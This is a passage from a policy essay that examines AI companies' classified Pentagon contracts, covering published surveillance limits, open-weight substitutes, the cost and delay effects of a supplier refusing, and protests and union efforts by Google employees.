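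The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the deal gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google defended the deal as responsible support for national security on standard industry terms, and said it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight.

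On 1 May the Pentagon named its eight classified-network suppliers in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The table shows what is public about their terms.

| Supplier | Date public | Permitted use | Limit on domestic surveillance | Control of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 23 February | All lawful use | None published | Not published |
| OpenAI | 27 February, revised 2 March | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with bought data | OpenAI, by its own account |
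| Google | Spring | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not" be used for it without human oversight | Google adjusts them on request |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | 1 May | Lawful operational use | None published | Not published |

The contracts may contain unpublished limits. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so this is weak evidence that no such section exists. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the department had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the eight contracts and asked whether the department was using AI to analyse bulk datasets containing Americans' data.

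### Models an agency can run itself

If every company in the table refused, an agency could still run an open-weight model on its own machines, beyond its maker's control.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. The Pentagon would be wary of using them, and in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring them from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). American and European alternatives are improving. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo as an American competitor to the Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). China's Kimi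 K3.1 Pro outscored Ergo on two coding tests.

A coding test is an imperfect guide to how well a model reads correspondence, which is generally an easier task. Staab and colleagues got useful guesses about Reddit users from models released in 2023, and any current open-weight model of a decent size should do better. An agency could probably use Ergo to summarise Pruitt's emails with little loss of quality. The stronger model would matter more for building the software that links her emails to her locations and purchases.

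Running the model takes powerful hardware, but not hardware that is unusual for a defence department. A model with a trillion parameters, such as the one the French company Mistral released in October, needs about a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes one byte, which means a server with several high-end chips. One server reading 10,000 tokens a second would take 58 days to get through the 50 billion tokens in a million files, and ten servers would take six days.

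The Pentagon is already pursuing this option. Michael said the department had signed up both open-source and proprietary suppliers because it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). DW describes one of the eight companies, the startup Reflection, as a maker of powerful open-source AI, although Warren noted in July that it had yet to release a model publicly.

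### When a refusal would bite

Reading a million files with the cheapest model costs about $5,000. Suppose its maker refuses and a willing substitute costs ten times as much. The job would then cost $50,000, or five cents a person. Human readers would cost $125 million, so the substitute would have to cost 25,000 times as much as the original before human readers became cheaper. Ergo's price suggests that even the tenfold increase overstates the effect of a refusal, because the substitute may be the cheaper model.

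The cost is better compared with what the agency thinks the results are worth, since no agency was going to pay for human readers. An official who would spend $20,000 on a speculative search of everybody's files would drop the idea at $50,000. By raising the cost, refusals can therefore stop the projects an agency values least, though agencies would cancel few federal programmes over an extra $30,000.

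Switching costs could matter more. If *c* is the original cost of a job, *m* the substitute's price multiple, *F* the one-off cost of switching and *n* the number of jobs that share it, then:

cost per job = (m × c) + (F / n)

Suppose the agency must spend $2 million on security approval, testing and new software to switch, and each job then costs $50,000 to run. A single job would cost $2.05 million, which might well lead the agency to drop it. Over 100 jobs, switching adds only $20,000 to each, for a total of $70,000 per job. A refusal therefore hinders an occasional search much more than a permanent programme, which is the greater threat to privacy.

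A weaker substitute can also cost more through its mistakes. In the earlier smuggling example, a model with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 9,999 people. If the substitute's rate were 2%, it would wrongly flag 19,998. Having analysts read the additional files would cost about $1.25 million, or 25 times as much as having the substitute do the initial reading. That expense might lead an agency that checks properly to give up, but an agency that skips the checks would question about 10,000 more innocent people at airports. This is a real argument against refusing, because the company with the most accurate model may avoid complicity but leave people like Pruitt to be screened by a worse one.

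Refusals are more effective for tasks that only the best models can do, which may include designing a system to merge an agency's databases. But a weaker model can narrow the gap by trying more than once. If Ergo's failures were independent, two attempts at each task in Amazon's test would raise its success rate from 65% to about 88%, at a fifth of Claude's cost. Repeated failures usually have a common cause, so the true gain would be smaller. It would also depend on being able to tell which attempt worked, which is easy for software that either runs or crashes but hard for a judgement that somebody is a smuggler.

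If every leading supplier had refused in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, wait, or use weaker models. But such unity is fragile. If three rivals each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse would be only about 51%. In practice their decisions aren't independent, and once xAI had accepted, the others had less to gain by refusing. A formal agreement among competitors to refuse might also raise antitrust problems.

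### Delay

In February, officials expected Anthropic to be hard to replace. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes one as saying that rival models were "just behind" for specialised government work, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that another conceded that replacing Anthropic would be massively disruptive.

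The Pentagon could sign a new supplier in a day, but it needed longer to put the supplier's model to work. Two months later, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies had authorisation to operate on classified networks. In the meantime, the military kept using the tools it already had. Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite Hegseth's ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The refusal probably disrupted the department's service for some months, but there is no public evidence that it delayed any surveillance project.

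The department also learned to keep several suppliers ready, much as Unit 8200 reduced its dependence on Microsoft by moving to Amazon. The next company to refuse will probably cause a shorter delay.

### Public notice and common terms

Publicity had a clearer effect. OpenAI's first wording left purchased data largely unprotected, and OpenAI changed it within three days because critics were comparing it with the terms Anthropic had refused. If Anthropic had quietly signed, OpenAI would have faced much less pressure to mention data brokers. The dispute also prompted Warren's questions. But the changed clause covers only one supplier, the contracts remain mostly secret, and a senator's questions about bulk analysis may go unanswered.

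One company's refusal has not produced the common terms some had hoped for across the industry. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic. The department also planned a working group with the leading AI companies. Google nevertheless accepted softer wording, and xAI had already accepted the general standard with no published limit. The companies ended up sharing the term the Pentagon wanted.

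A Pentagon official acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials later hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. A refusal can set an industry standard only if other companies expect to benefit from following it, and in 2026 they saw Anthropic, the first to try, designated a security risk.

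### Employees

The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 Google employees signed an open letter urging the company to refuse classified military work, and that news of the deal broke within hours. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a longer campaign inside the company. He writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that it then quietly signed.

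A Google director left in June over the contracts, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer. Resignations can hurt a company that competes for scarce researchers, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next contract or to notice a breach of the current one.

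Staff pressure has worked better against individual projects. Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. This kind of refusal is easier to win because a company can give up one project without losing the Pentagon as a customer.

DeepMind's British staff are now trying to organise. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that on 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot covering about 1,000 employees. Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout. Winning the ballot would give the objectors an organisation that continues when one of them resigns, but it would not give staff a formal say over whom Google sells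 to, because compulsory union recognition in Britain generally covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.
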